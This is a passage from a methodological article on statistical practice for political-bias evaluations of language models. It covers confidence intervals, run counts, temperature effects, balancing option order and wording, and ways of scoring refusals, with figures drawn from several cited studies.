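| 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% |
| 90 of 100 | 84% to 96% | 83% to 94% |
| 98 of 100 | 95% to 101% | 93% to 99% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% to 100% | 96% to 100% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods on simulated data with known true probabilities. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which the simple margin relies on.) With 100 data points, the simple 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals performed well even on small samples, as did Bayesian intervals that start by treating every value of p as equally likely. Both take a line or two of code, so there is little reason to use the simple margin for a lopsided result.

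### Comparing two models

Say one model picks the progressive statement in 75 of 100 runs and another picks it in 60 of 100. The standard error of the difference combines the two separate errors:

√(0.75 × 0.25/100 + 0.60 × 0.40/100) = 0.065

The difference is 15 points, with a margin of about 13 points (1.96 × 6.5), which gives an interval of 2 to 28 points. The interval excludes zero, so the models probably differ on this prompt, but the gap could be trivial or very large. The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend gives a probability of about 99% that the first model's true rate is higher.

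The two models' separate intervals overlap, at roughly 67% to 83% and 50% to 70%, but the models may still differ. The test is whether the interval for the difference between them includes zero, although readers often take overlapping error bars to mean that there is no real difference. If the models had given the same shares in 20 runs each (15 and 12), the interval for the difference would run from −14 to 44 points, and the tester could not say which model leaned further.

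A tester can also work out the number of runs in advance. If two models' true probabilities are 75% and 60%, a test with 100 runs per model has only about a 63% chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80%, a common target, takes about 150 runs per model. Reaching the same target takes about 385 runs per model if the probabilities are 60% and 50%, and about 1,560 if they are 55% and 50%. A hundred runs are enough to distinguish a model that splits its answers about evenly from one that strongly favors one side, but too few to rank models with similar probabilities.

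Comparing more models makes it more likely that some differences will appear significant by chance. Twenty models allow 190 comparisons between models on each statement pair. Even if all 20 had the same probability of choosing a given statement, an average of nine or ten comparisons would be significant at the 5% level.

If two models answer the same statement pairs, the tester can subtract one model's share from the other's on each pair and calculate the standard error from those differences. Miller recommends this because models tend to score high or low on the same questions, and subtraction removes that shared variation. When the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this method halves the variance of the comparison.

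### Why repeats at temperature 0 add almost nothing

At temperature 0, a hundred runs of a one-letter question return essentially the same letter every time. Counting them as 100 separate observations gives a Wilson interval of 96% to 100%, which is misleading because the tester really has one observation. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives this overstated sample size as a reason for using a temperature of 0.5.

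Outputs still vary somewhat at temperature 0, because of rounding and the way servers group requests. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of a large open-weight model produced 80 different texts. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for a small Llama model. One-letter answers vary only when the options are nearly tied, so repeats at temperature 0 can reveal a near-tie but can't measure how strong a preference is.

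In *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Kurtulus and Kruspe tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek's chat model and xAI's Grok 3 mini on the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements for Germany's 2025 federal election. They submitted each statement to each model 100 times, with "agree", "neutral" and "disagree" as the options. They set the temperature to 0 and used the repeated runs to capture any remaining variation. They chose 100 runs as a practical compromise and did not calculate the number statistically.

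DeepSeek's answers hardly varied from run to run. ChatGPT's varied noticeably on four statements in German and one in English, about turning asylum seekers back at the border. Grok's varied most, possibly because Grok 3 mini reasons before it answers. For most statements, one run would have given nearly the same result as 100. At temperature 1, the same number of requests would have measured how evenly each model's answers were split.

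Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get rid of noise, because this can widen the differences between questions as well as shift the average. In one of his examples, a model's probabilities of answering correctly are spread evenly between one-third and 1 across true/false questions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 then increases the variance between questions about fivefold.

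### Reading the probabilities directly

If a model answers with a single letter and the tester can see the token probabilities, the tester can read the probability of each answer to that prompt directly from one run. Repeating the prompt 1,000 times would only estimate these probabilities to within about 3 percentage points.

Reading the probabilities of the options takes more work when the model writes a few words before its answer. *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, the study of simulated shoppers, looks for the first token that settles the choice, such as the "P" in "I would choose Pampers". It takes the probabilities of the options at that point and rescales them to add up to 1. The study calls the option that the model actually picks the "model choice" and these rescaled probabilities the "model belief" for that run, a term that doesn't imply the model believes anything.

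The words before that token can differ between runs, so the tester averages the belief over several runs. At temperature 1, with no cut-offs on the sampling, this average matches the average choice, but the belief varies less from run to run, because:

variance of choice = variance of belief + average of b(1 − b)

Here b is the probability the model assigns to one option in a given run. The last term is the randomness from sampling the final answer, which is removed by reading the probability directly.

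In the earlier example of a model reasoning about a tax, the model's belief in statement a is 0.60 or 0.10, depending on how the reasoning starts. The variance of its choices is 0.234 and the variance of its belief is 0.062, so a tester who counts choices needs almost four times as many runs as one who averages beliefs to get the same precision.

The reduction in runs was larger in the shopping experiment, which used GPT-4o and 1,000 runs at each of 16 prices. The average variance was 0.1109 for choices and 0.0046 for beliefs, a ratio of about 24. To estimate the model's sensitivity to price within 10% of its true value, with 95% confidence, the researchers needed 93 runs per price when they counted choices and 5 when they read beliefs. With the newer GPT-5.2, reading beliefs cut the number of runs needed by a factor of about six.

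Demanding one-word answers makes responses easier to read, but it can also change the results. When the researchers tried it, the share of runs in which the model chose Pampers changed more sharply with price than it did with free wording. Asking the model to state its own probabilities worked even less well. It gave Pampers between 42% and 49% at every price, although in the main experiment it almost always chose Pampers when that was the cheaper brand. A forced choice with one-letter answers is also easy to read, but its probabilities may not match what the model would choose in a sentence.

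Didenko and colleagues note that commercial APIs rarely return these probabilities, so the method often can't be used with them. Even with full access, it may save little with a reasoning model. If the reasoning has already reached an answer, the probability of the final letter is close to 0 or 1 in every run, and the belief varies almost as much between runs as the choice does. For those models, the tester still has to repeat the whole run and count the answers.

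### How many runs were enough in practice

In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) measured how quickly results stabilize. He put 143 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey, to four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and compared their answers with those of people in six countries. The models answered using both greedy decoding and sampling at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.9. Each sample was a complete questionnaire in one conversation, so earlier answers could affect later ones.

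His main measure rescales all answers to run from 0 to 1, then averages the squared differences between the model's answers and the human averages. The distance between the United States and the United Kingdom is 0.009, and between Germany and Iran it is 0.069. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering, its distance from Americans was 0.188 with greedy decoding and 0.022 with sampling. The greedy distance is more than twice the gap between Germany and Iran, while the sampled distance is closer to the gap between the United States and the United Kingdom. The greedy distance from Americans was larger in all eight combinations of model and prompt type, though sometimes only slightly. This is probably because greedy decoding gives only the model's single most likely answer, which is then compared with an average over many people.

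The squared difference took about 100 samples to settle to within 0.005 of its final value. A second measure, which compares the full distribution of answers, took several hundred, as expected when rare answers matter. Libovický recommends at least 100 samples in his conclusion, though his abstract says "dozens". Most of the earlier studies he lists used between one and ten. His figure of 100 isn't a general minimum, because it comes from small models and a distance averaged over 143 questions. It does agree with the arithmetic for a single prompt, where 100 answers give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

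Far fewer runs can be enough when each run produces a score from many questions, because much of the randomness in the separate answers cancels out. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* used four runs per model and language. Four runs would be nearly useless for a single statement pair, but a Political Compass score combines 18 economic or 43 social items. GPT-3.5's economic score was 4.8 units further right in French than in English, and the standard deviation of that gap across the four runs was 1.1, so four runs were plenty to show a difference of that size.

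The repeated runs can't settle the order of models with close scores. GPT-4o and Mistral Large were 0.064 units apart on the English social axis. The variances across runs give that difference a standard error of about 0.21, more than three times its size. According to the study, the order of models this close together may not be stable.

For an average over many questions, extra runs soon add little precision. In another example from Miller, a model's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance of the average by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

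### Other wordings

Ten thousand runs of one prompt would bring the margin down to about 1 point, but they would not show how the model answers the same question in other words. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* reworded the English questionnaire by machine-translating it into German and back, which changed 53 of the 62 items. The economic scores of four of the five models moved by between 0.9 and 2.5 units, while the standard errors of the original four-run averages were only about 0.1 to 0.35 units. The two sets of answers came from separate sessions, so wording may not explain the whole shift.

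Similarly, in the Wahl-O-Mat audit, ChatGPT's answers were almost constant over 100 runs within each language but differed between languages. They matched the positions of the German Greens on 58% of the 38 statements in English and 84% in German, a difference of ten statements. A tester who used only one language would have seen a stable result and missed this difference.

Didenko and colleagues cite a calculation in which going from one run to 20 raised a generalizability coefficient from 0.347 to 0.365. The coefficient ranges from 0 to 1 and indicates how well scores would hold up under other test conditions.

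## How much of the choice comes from order and wording?

Suppose a model ignores what the statements say and always picks the first one in a pair. If statement a comes first in all 100 runs, the model picks it every time, and the Wilson interval for its lean is 96% to 100%. More runs would narrow the interval without correcting the error. If the tester puts b first in half of the runs, the same model picks a in half of them, so its lean is 50%. Questionnaires have the same weakness. *Navigating the digital spectrum* calculates that a model that always picks the first option on the Political Compass gets a social score of +4.36, well into the authoritarian half.

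*JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeated published political science studies with a model, shows that repeating a request reveals little about the effect of option order. When the researchers resent 493 requests to choose between two options unchanged, the model picked the same winner in 98.6%. When they swapped the order of the two options, the winner changed in 8.8% of the pairs in one study and 8.5% in another.

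### Separating content from order

The tester needs results from both orders to separate the two influences. Let p1 be the share of usable answers that pick statement a when it comes first, and p2 the share that pick it when it comes second. Statement a is the same statement in both orders, whatever letter labels it in the prompt.

content preference = (p1 + p2) ÷ 2

order effect = (p1 − p2) ÷ 2

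If a model picks statement a in 90% of runs when a comes first and in 50% when it comes second, its content preference for a is 70%, and the order effect is 20 points in either direction. A tester who always put a first would report a 90% preference for a, while one who always put b first would report no lean.

| Behaviour | p1 | p2 | Content preference | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first statement | 100% | 0% | 50% | +50 points |
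| Prefers a, with a pull towards the first | 90% | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| Prefers a, with a pull towards the second | 60% | 80% | 70% | −10 points |
| Always picks a | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Balancing the order doesn't require more runs. With 50 usable answers in each order, the 90% and 50% in the example give a margin of error of about ±8 points for both the content preference and the order effect, compared with ±9 for a plain share of 70% from 100 answers.

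The first statement is usually also labelled "a", so swapping the statements changes both its position and its label. Averaging the results from the two orders cancels both influences, but the difference between those results doesn't show whether position or label caused it. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated them by varying position, label and the direction of the question independently. Huang ran 1.35 million trials at temperature 1, using 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. When the options were "yes" and "no", the Gemini models leaned towards the one printed first, and every sizeable position effect in a Claude model was towards the one printed last. With other labels, the same model could lean the other way. Testers therefore can't correct results from a single order with a standard adjustment for each company's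 models.

### Why order matters most near a tie

Suppose coming first adds 1 to a statement's logit. If the model is otherwise evenly split between statements a and b, it picks a 73% of the time when a comes first and 27% when a comes second. The order effect, which is half the difference, is 23 percentage points. If the content already puts a ahead by 3 on the logit scale, the same push from order gives shares of 98% and 88%, and the order effect is only 5 percentage points.

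Huang's results followed this pattern. Changing the form of the question made almost no difference when a model clearly favored one side of a dilemma, and the largest differences came when its choices were nearly evenly split. A small order effect can therefore mean that a model is insensitive to order, or that the test has no questions on which its choices are nearly even.

A non-political test gives an idea of how large the effect of order can be. In *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, Alonso (2026) had 42 models choose between two ordinary words, such as "sweet" and "bitter" or "river" and "forest". Each model was given each of the 30 pairs ten times in each order at temperature 0.7, both with and without a short sentence of context first. Across the 48,316 usable answers, the models picked the first word 60.4% of the time.

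That figure combines quite different conditions. Without a context sentence, the models picked the first word 75.8% of the time in the original order and 59.3% of the time in the swapped order, so they picked the originally first word 40.7% of the time when it came second. With p1 at 75.8% and p2 at 40.7%, the content preference is 58% and the order effect is about 18 points. The content preference differs from 50% because the models favored some words over others. For example, they chose "sweet" over "bitter" 91% of the time across both orders.

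With a context sentence, the same calculation gives an order effect of only about 3 points. These sentences often gave the models a reason to choose, and one about black coffee raised the share for "bitter" from 10% to nearly 100%. This fits the idea that order matters mainly when a model has little other reason to choose. For a political pair on which a model has a clear preference, 18 points is therefore probably too high a guess for the order effect, but it may be realistic for a pair on which the model has no preference.

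The models also differed a lot in how often they picked the first word. Over all conditions, a small model from Liquid AI picked it 82% of the time, while the two OpenAI models averaged 48%. Alonso published the study as a technical report and warns against giving too much weight to the rankings of open-weight models. Several providers served the same model during the test, and its share of first choices could differ by up to about 8 points between them.

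### Order effects in policy choices and other questions

Order can still change a large share of the answers when the options are policies. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, three open-weight models answered as survey participants from Chile, France and Brazil, choosing between two policy proposals at temperature 0. Swapping the proposals changed between 12.3% and 31.2% of the choices, depending on the model, the country and the prompt. In the French and Brazilian data, Gemma and Qwen favoured the option labelled A, and Ministral favoured B. Temperature 0 probably made these percentages larger, since greedy decoding always picks the more likely answer, so even a small effect of order can reverse the choice when two proposals are nearly tied.

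Other recent results show much smaller effects. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), the average pull towards the first option was 2.1 points, and 83% of model-question combinations gave the same answer in all 33 runs, which covered both orders. GPT-5 mini was the exception, with a pull towards the last option of up to 23 points in yes/no questions and 13 points in forced choices, but a pull of 16 points towards the first option when it restated its view in an open format.

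The direction of the order effect can also depend on what the options contain. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) compared pairs of résumés of similar quality and found that GPT-4o mini favoured the first candidate when both were in the top tier and the second in the three lower tiers. If political statements work the same way, a model might favour the first of two statements it finds acceptable and the second of two it finds objectionable. Nobody appears to have tested this for politics, but the possibility is a reason to calculate the order effect separately for each pair. An average can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. In the second study in *JEV versus LLMs*, the average pull was only 0.3 percentage points even though 8.5% of the winners changed, because some changed in one direction and some in the other.

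*Polyglots or Multitudes?* (2026) found similar variation when over thirty multilingual models answered multiple-choice questions about values, with the order and symbols of the options changed. All the models agreed on some questions however the options were arranged, but their answers were split on others.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) left four models, including two versions of Gemini 3, out of a comparison because of excessive refusals, instability or response-order bias. This avoids misleading scores, but readers learn nothing about those models' political lean.

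Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, kept every model and shuffled the options at random for each run. They asked eight models to recommend actions in crises between states, five times per prompt at temperature 1. The models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the prompts about escalation. Since the order changed between runs, both random sampling and order effects could contribute to this variation. Shuffling keeps a preference for one position in the list from biasing the average, but testers can separate order effects from random sampling only if they also record the order in each run, as Jensen and colleagues did.

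### HARDCHOICES

*Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, July 2026) introduced HARDCHOICES, a political test that presents its options in both orders. Most tests of political bias place a model on a scale from left to right, but Nikolaev chose issues that divide people within the same camp and on which a reasonable person could take either side. For example, Germany has closed its nuclear power stations, while France still relies on its own. Sex work is legal and regulated in Germany and New Zealand, but paying for it is a crime in Sweden.

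For each issue, the model receives two opposing stances and answers on a five-point scale from support for one to support for the other. The midpoint means indifference, and no single answer can support both stances. Because neither stance naturally comes first, the model gets the question in both orders. Two answers supporting the same stance count as a position, and two midpoint answers count as indifference. If the answers support different stances, they count as inconsistent.

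Both large and small models rarely gave neutral answers, and they were often inconsistent. When they did take positions, they agreed with each other to a degree that Nikolaev calls remarkable. Averaging scores across the two orders would hide the difference between indifference and inconsistency. A model that mildly favours whichever stance is listed second has an average score at the midpoint, as does a model that answers neutrally both times.

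However, one answer per order can't show how strong an inconsistency is, particularly at temperature 0. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model picks stance a 52% of the time when it comes first and 48% when it comes second. Its order effect is only 2 points. At temperature 0 it always picks a in the first order and never in the second, so its order effect appears to be 50 points, the same as for a model that ignores the content. A model with shares of 90% and 60% would pick a in both orders at temperature 0 and seem consistent, although its order effect at temperature 1 is 15 points. A model that rarely chooses the midpoint and looks incoherent can therefore still be close to indifferent on many of the issues.

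### Asking a comparison in both directions

Wording can bias a test in the same way as order. A tester who submits a claim and its opposite separately, as Ceron and colleagues did, can use the same arithmetic to distinguish a model's position from a tendency to agree with any statement.

In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested opposing statements about seven disputes between the United States and China. One statement said that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and its reverse said that it would do more to undermine stability. Eleven models rated their agreement with each version 64 times in English and 64 times in Mandarin, giving 19,712 responses. The researchers converted every answer to a scale from −2 (most favourable to China) to +2 (most favourable to the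 United States). They call the average score of the two versions the *net bias* and half the difference between their scores the *swing*.

Mistral Small agreed with almost everything, averaging +1.22 on a scale from −2 to +2, but its net bias was only +0.05, which is not significantly different from zero. With a single version of each item, a tester could have made it look pro-American or pro-Chinese by choosing which version to use. Qwen3.6 Plus had a net bias of −0.73, which remained after the reversal. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tended to disagree, with an average of −0.69. Braun also found a tendency to answer "no" in an earlier generation of models, so a tester can't assume that models always tend to agree.

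Equal swings don't show that Mistral and Qwen agree equally readily. Guey and colleagues conclude that they do from the swing of 0.22 reported for both models. But if Mistral's agreement averages 1.22, half the difference between the two directions must also average at least 1.22 when calculated item by item. The published 0.22 apparently comes from averaging over the topics first. Agreement counts as pro-American on some topics and pro-Chinese on others, so most of it cancels before the swing is calculated. This problem doesn't affect the finding that Mistral's net bias is close to zero.

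For a similar reason, a small overall effect of direction doesn't rule out agreement bias. The direction of the claim accounted for only 0.13% of the variation in scores, but Guey and colleagues point out that an equal tendency to agree with both versions would cancel out of that figure. Agreement bias has to be measured for each model, and preferably for each item.

A statement pair removes part of this problem, because a model can't agree with both statements. But one statement may still affirm something that the other denies, such as "The state should ban this" and "The state should not ban this". Huang found that some models tend to give an affirmative verdict whatever the question. GPT-5.6 Luna, with its reasoning turned off, showed almost no bias when Huang compared its yes/no answers about approving and opposing the same action. But when Huang used neutral labels and every combination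 of order and direction, the model's pull towards the affirmative verdict was 0.42 out of a maximum of 1.

Swapping the order of the two statements about the ban wouldn't reveal a preference for affirmative statements, because the affirmative statement would still be the one in favour of the ban. The tester would need a second version in which the side against the ban makes the affirmative claim, such as "The state should allow this" against "The state should not allow this". *DeFrame* (2026) found that scores on tests of fairness towards social groups varied significantly even between wordings with the same meaning, such as "A is better than B" and "B is worse than A".

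### Does phrasing matter a little or a lot?

Published studies seem to disagree about how much phrasing matters. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, concluded that it hardly matters. They gave three political questionnaires to seven models, using ten different prompts. On the five axes in their main results, differences between models accounted for 90% to 98% of the variation in scores, and differences between prompts for 0.4% to 1.7%.

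The ten prompts differed only in a short introduction to each statement, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition:" or "Give your verdict on the following proposition:". The statements, answer options and other instructions stayed the same. Sakhawat and colleagues kept the original statements because rewording an established questionnaire could change what it measures. So their result doesn't show how much the wording of the political statements matters.

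Within that limit, the result looks solid. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the analysis can't separate random variation from cases in which a prompt moved one model left and another right. But even if all the unexplained variation came from the prompts, their share would be at most about 10% on any of the five axes. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to +10, each model's score had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.4 points across the ten prompts.

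Percentages of variation are hard to apply to other tests, however, because they depend on how different the models are. Grok 4.1 Fast had an average economic score of +3.0, while the other six models were between −2.5 and −6.3. Grok alone accounts for almost three-quarters of the variation between the models. For these prompts, leaving it out only lowers the share of variation due to the model from about 99% to 96%, calculated from the published averages. But if a change in wording moved scores by a standard deviation of 1 point, it would account for about 11% of the variation with Grok in the sample and 39% without it, even though its effect on each model would be the same.

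Most of the evidence for large effects comes from changes to the question itself. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They tested ten models on ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, running each prompt five times. In the multiple-choice format, changing the terms reversed the side the model supported in 24.0% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 7.3% for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, but Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

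All ten models shifted towards the side that normally uses the term, by 0.16 to 1.55 points on a five-point scale. Random variation between runs can't explain this, because it would move the answers in both directions.

The results of these two studies can both be correct because the studies measure different things. Sakhawat and colleagues changed words that carry almost no political information, while Macmillan-Scott and colleagues changed words that people use to signal a side, and they acknowledge that the terms in a pair may not mean exactly the same thing. A model that responds differently to "illegal immigrants" may be copying the apparent politics of the question or responding to a real difference in what the words imply. The outcome measures also differ. One study compares variation between models with variation between prompts, and the other counts how often a single model changes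 sides.

Neutral rewording of the statements falls between these cases. In the back-translation test described earlier, most models' economic scores moved by several times the spread that Sakhawat and colleagues found across their introductions. The comparison is rough because the models and sessions differed, but it suggests that rewording a statement affects scores more than rewording the sentence that introduces it.

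A few words can also have a large effect if they settle an ambiguity. In the study of policy choices in three countries, the prompt gave each simulated participant's political position as a bare number. When the researchers added that the ends of the scale meant extreme left and extreme right, Qwen3-32B changed between 20.5% and 28.1% of its choices. Without the labels, the left-right divide over the proposals among simulated participants in Chile was roughly the reverse of the real one (correlation −0.44). With the labels and the same order of proposals, the correlation was +0.41.

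The studies that change the statements are more relevant to a test with statement pairs. If ten introductions to the same 24 pairs all produce the same lean, the introduction doesn't matter much, but the lean could still change if someone else wrote the pairs.

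## How should a refusal be counted?

Two models receive the same statement pair 100 times each. Model X picks statement a 8 times and statement b twice, and passes the other 90 times. Model Y picks a 60 times and b 40 times. Which of them looks more one-sided depends on what the tester does with X's 90 passes:

| Treatment of the passes | Lean of X towards a | Lean of Y towards a |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 80% | 60% |
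| Count each as half an a and half a b | 53% | 60% |
| Count them all as b | 8% | 60% |
| Count them all as a | 98% | 60% |

Model X scores as more one-sided than the other model if the tester drops the refusals and as less one-sided if the tester splits them, although the replies are the same in both cases.

### Kinds of non-answer

A pass is the easiest non-answer to recognise, because the prompt lists it as an option and the script only has to match a word. Without that option, a model may refuse outright ("I can't help with that request"), argue both sides without choosing, or object to the question itself. Other replies are invalid because they are empty, cut off or in the wrong format.

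Both-sides replies are the hardest to classify, because some of them are centrist answers rather than refusals. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, separates the two by asking whether the model presents the view as its own. Under this rule, a model that calls an issue a toss-up has taken a position, but one that declines to take sides and then lists each side's arguments has refused.

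A reply can also both decline and answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore records abstaining and attempting an answer separately. In one of its experiments, on factual questions and maths problems, the researchers altered the internal computations of several models to make them abstain more. One of them, Qwen 3.5, then abstained in 88% of its replies, but 60% of all its replies both abstained and attempted an answer. Of these 180 mixed replies, 173 rejected the question's premise. A script that sorts replies into "refused" and "answered" would have to count each mixed reply as one or the other.

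Disclaimers raise the same problem in a milder form. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small open-weight models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. Among the replies that answered, 28 of 160 about Americans opened with a reminder that the model was an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. Kashif and colleagues recommend a third category for replies that disclaim and then answer.

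### How testers detect them

The easiest method is to search for phrases typical of refusals. Kashif and colleagues flagged any reply that contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", and any reply shorter than 50 characters. When they checked the 67 matches in their first set of 360 replies by hand, four were full answers with one of the phrases somewhere in the middle. In a paired test, the length rule would flag every valid answer, since a valid answer is one letter.

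A mismatched apostrophe nearly hid a difference in refusal rates. In the second set of replies, 20 refusals of prompts about North Koreans had a curly apostrophe in "can't", but the search matched only a straight one, so it found only 71 of the 91 refusals. This made Llama 3.1, the only model that refused, look fairly even-handed, with a refusal rate for North Koreans 1.15 times the rate for Americans instead of the correct 1.76. Tests in several languages also need a phrase list for each language, and Amayuelas and colleagues had people check the matches.

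Another method is to have a second language model judge each reply. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of bias about international conflicts, automatic detectors and a judge model agreed on whether the model had refused in 96.5% of replies. That figure excludes replies on which the judge contradicted itself when the order of the material changed. The detectors and the judge agreed almost as often on whether the model had rejected a premise, but this agreement was weaker after correcting for chance (0.71, compared with 0.86 for refusals, where 1 is perfect agreement).

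Strict format rules can cause a study to count answers as refusals. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked nine models about 48 Swiss referendums, told them to reply with only "yes" or "no", and counted ambiguous or multi-paragraph replies as refusals. A reply that argued for three paragraphs and then ended in "yes" could therefore be counted as a refusal.

Even with an explicit pass option, its position in the list affects whether a model abstains. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), a model chose "unknown" on a social-bias test 92.6% of the time when that option came first and about 95% of the time when it came second or third. Although these totals are close, the model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the questions when only the position of the options changed. Swapping statements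 a and b doesn't balance this effect if "pass" always stays at the end.

### Dropping non-answers, or rerunning until an answer comes

The definition of lean as a share of usable answers already excludes non-answers, so the tester doesn't have to invent an opinion for a model that gave none. This measure also describes what users see when they do get an answer.

Dropping refusals works best if the option to pass draws answers proportionally from both sides. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) offers some evidence that it does, from tests of social stereotypes. When the researchers added a neutral option such as "Prefer not to answer", the split between the remaining answers rarely moved by more than 5 percentage points. Political pairs may behave differently, and a small average shift is weak evidence about a model that passes nine times out of ten.

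For model X, dropping refusals leaves ten answers, and the 80% result has a Wilson interval of 49% to 94%. Reporting only "80%" hides both the small sample and the 90 refusals. Some tests can lose even more answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer questions about their preferences with "equal preference" or "depends", and these made up 48% to 100% of replies, depending on the model. The researchers excluded these replies because ties would have ruined the ranking they needed. They note that a forced choice would have made the same models appear to have clear preferences.

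Some testers rerun the prompt until they have a full set of answers. Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Persona Setting Pitfall*, submitted each political statement 100 times at temperature 1.0 and ran extra prompts to replace the 1–2% of replies that were refusals. This gives every statement the same sample size, but the expected lean is exactly the one that dropping gives. If a model picks a with probability pₐ, b with probability p_b and passes with probability q, the chance that its first real answer is a is:

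pₐ + q·pₐ + q²·pₐ + … = pₐ ÷ (1 − q) = pₐ ÷ (pₐ + p_b)

For model X, that is 0.08/0.10, or 80% again. The tester would need about 1,000 runs to collect 100 answers, and if a model always refused, the script would never finish. This matters little at a refusal rate of 1–2%. At 90%, a table showing "100 answers per model" would hide how often X refuses unless it also gave the number of runs.

The equivalence holds only if the prompt stays the same. A tester who repeats the question with a sterner instruction is measuring the response to a different prompt.

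### Midpoint coding

Midpoint coding scores a non-answer as if it were a centrist answer. On a scale from 0 to 10, a refusal becomes a 5. With two statements, it counts as half an a and half a b. If r is the answer rate and L the lean among usable answers, the result is:

midpoint-coded lean = rL + (1 − r)/2 = 50% + r(L − 50%)

If each refusal counts as 50%, a model's distance from an even split is multiplied by its answer rate. Model X is 30 points from an even split when it answers, but it answers only 10% of the time, so its overall score is 53%, just 3 points from even.

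There is a reasonable case for this. Someone who asks a political question and gets arguments for both sides may well not be pushed in either direction, and if the tester wants to measure the average push per question asked, X does push less than Y. The method also keeps every question in the score, which helps with statistics that can't handle missing values.

Counting a refusal as a midpoint answer makes it look the same as a moderate opinion, though someone who asks a model about abortion and gets no answer hasn't heard a moderate view. It can also inflate a model's measured agreement with political parties. In a separate part of his study, Barmettler gave models 67 questions from Smartvote, a Swiss voting aid, on a scale from 0 (no) to 100 (yes), and filled in 50 for any reply he couldn't read. To score a model's agreement with a party, he averaged the squared differences between their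 answers, divided that by 100², and subtracted the result from 100%. Since no answer is more than 50 points from the midpoint, a model that refused every question would get at least 75% agreement with every party in parliament.

Barmettler limited the effect of refusals by leaving out four models that each refused more than 25% of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the most, at 83.6%. His main finding from the questionnaire, that the models cluster to the left of the average Swiss parliamentarian, also held when he used other values for the missing answers. Such a check takes almost no work and is much more persuasive than an argument about which value is right.

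Tools that score the text of a reply can produce the same distortion without anyone choosing it. Kashif and colleagues first scored only the replies that answered, using a dictionary of biased words, and the average score for North Koreans was 2.16 times the score for Americans. When they added the refusals, the ratio fell to 1.95. A polite refusal contains few biased words, so the group that Llama refused more often came out looking better treated. (The contrast has a complication, since a model might refuse prompts about North Korea because of sanctions.)

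### Worst-case bounds

A tester can also leave the missing answers open and ask how far they could move the result. In n runs, a model picks a A times, picks b B times, and gives M non-answers. If every non-answer had been a b, the lean towards a would be A/n. If every one had been an a, it would be (A + M)/n. Any other split lies in between, so:

A/n ≤ lean ≤ (A + M)/n

For model X, the bounds are 8/100 and 98/100. The distance between the bounds is always M/n, the share of non-answers. Midpoint coding gives a lean of 53%, which is exactly halfway between the bounds, but it doesn't show how far apart they are.

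Unlike a confidence interval, these bounds do not narrow with more runs if the proportions stay the same. After 10,000 runs, X would have 1,000 usable answers and a margin of about ±2.5 points around its 80%, but the bounds would still run from 8% to 98%.

A range of 90 points is useless for most purposes, and critics of the method can fairly say that nobody expects the model would have chosen the same answer in all 90 passes. A survey respondent who refuses a question usually has an opinion, but a model that passes may have no particular answer to withhold. The bounds are best read as the range of results possible if the model had been forced to choose every time.

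Still, counting every refusal as a no and then as a yes can settle a question when the difference is large. Barmettler found that Mistral Large voted yes on 17% of the referendums in German and 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. But it refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% is based on about 28 votes. Barmettler calculates that the Romansh yes rate would fall to about 48% if every refusal had been a no. It would rise to about 90% if every refusal had been a yes. Both figures are far above the 17% in German, so the refusals can't explain the difference between the languages.

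When there are few refusals, the bounds are narrow enough for everyday use. At an answer rate of 98%, they are 2 points apart, which is less than the sampling error of most tests.

### Averages over different questions

Refusals can also distort an average over several pairs. Suppose two models have the same leans, 90% progressive on an abortion pair and 50% on each of two other pairs. The first model answers all three and averages 63%. The second never answers the abortion pair, so it averages 50%. The 13-point gap comes entirely from which pairs each model answered. This *mix effect* would apply to the models in Anomify's test that never chose a side on abortion.

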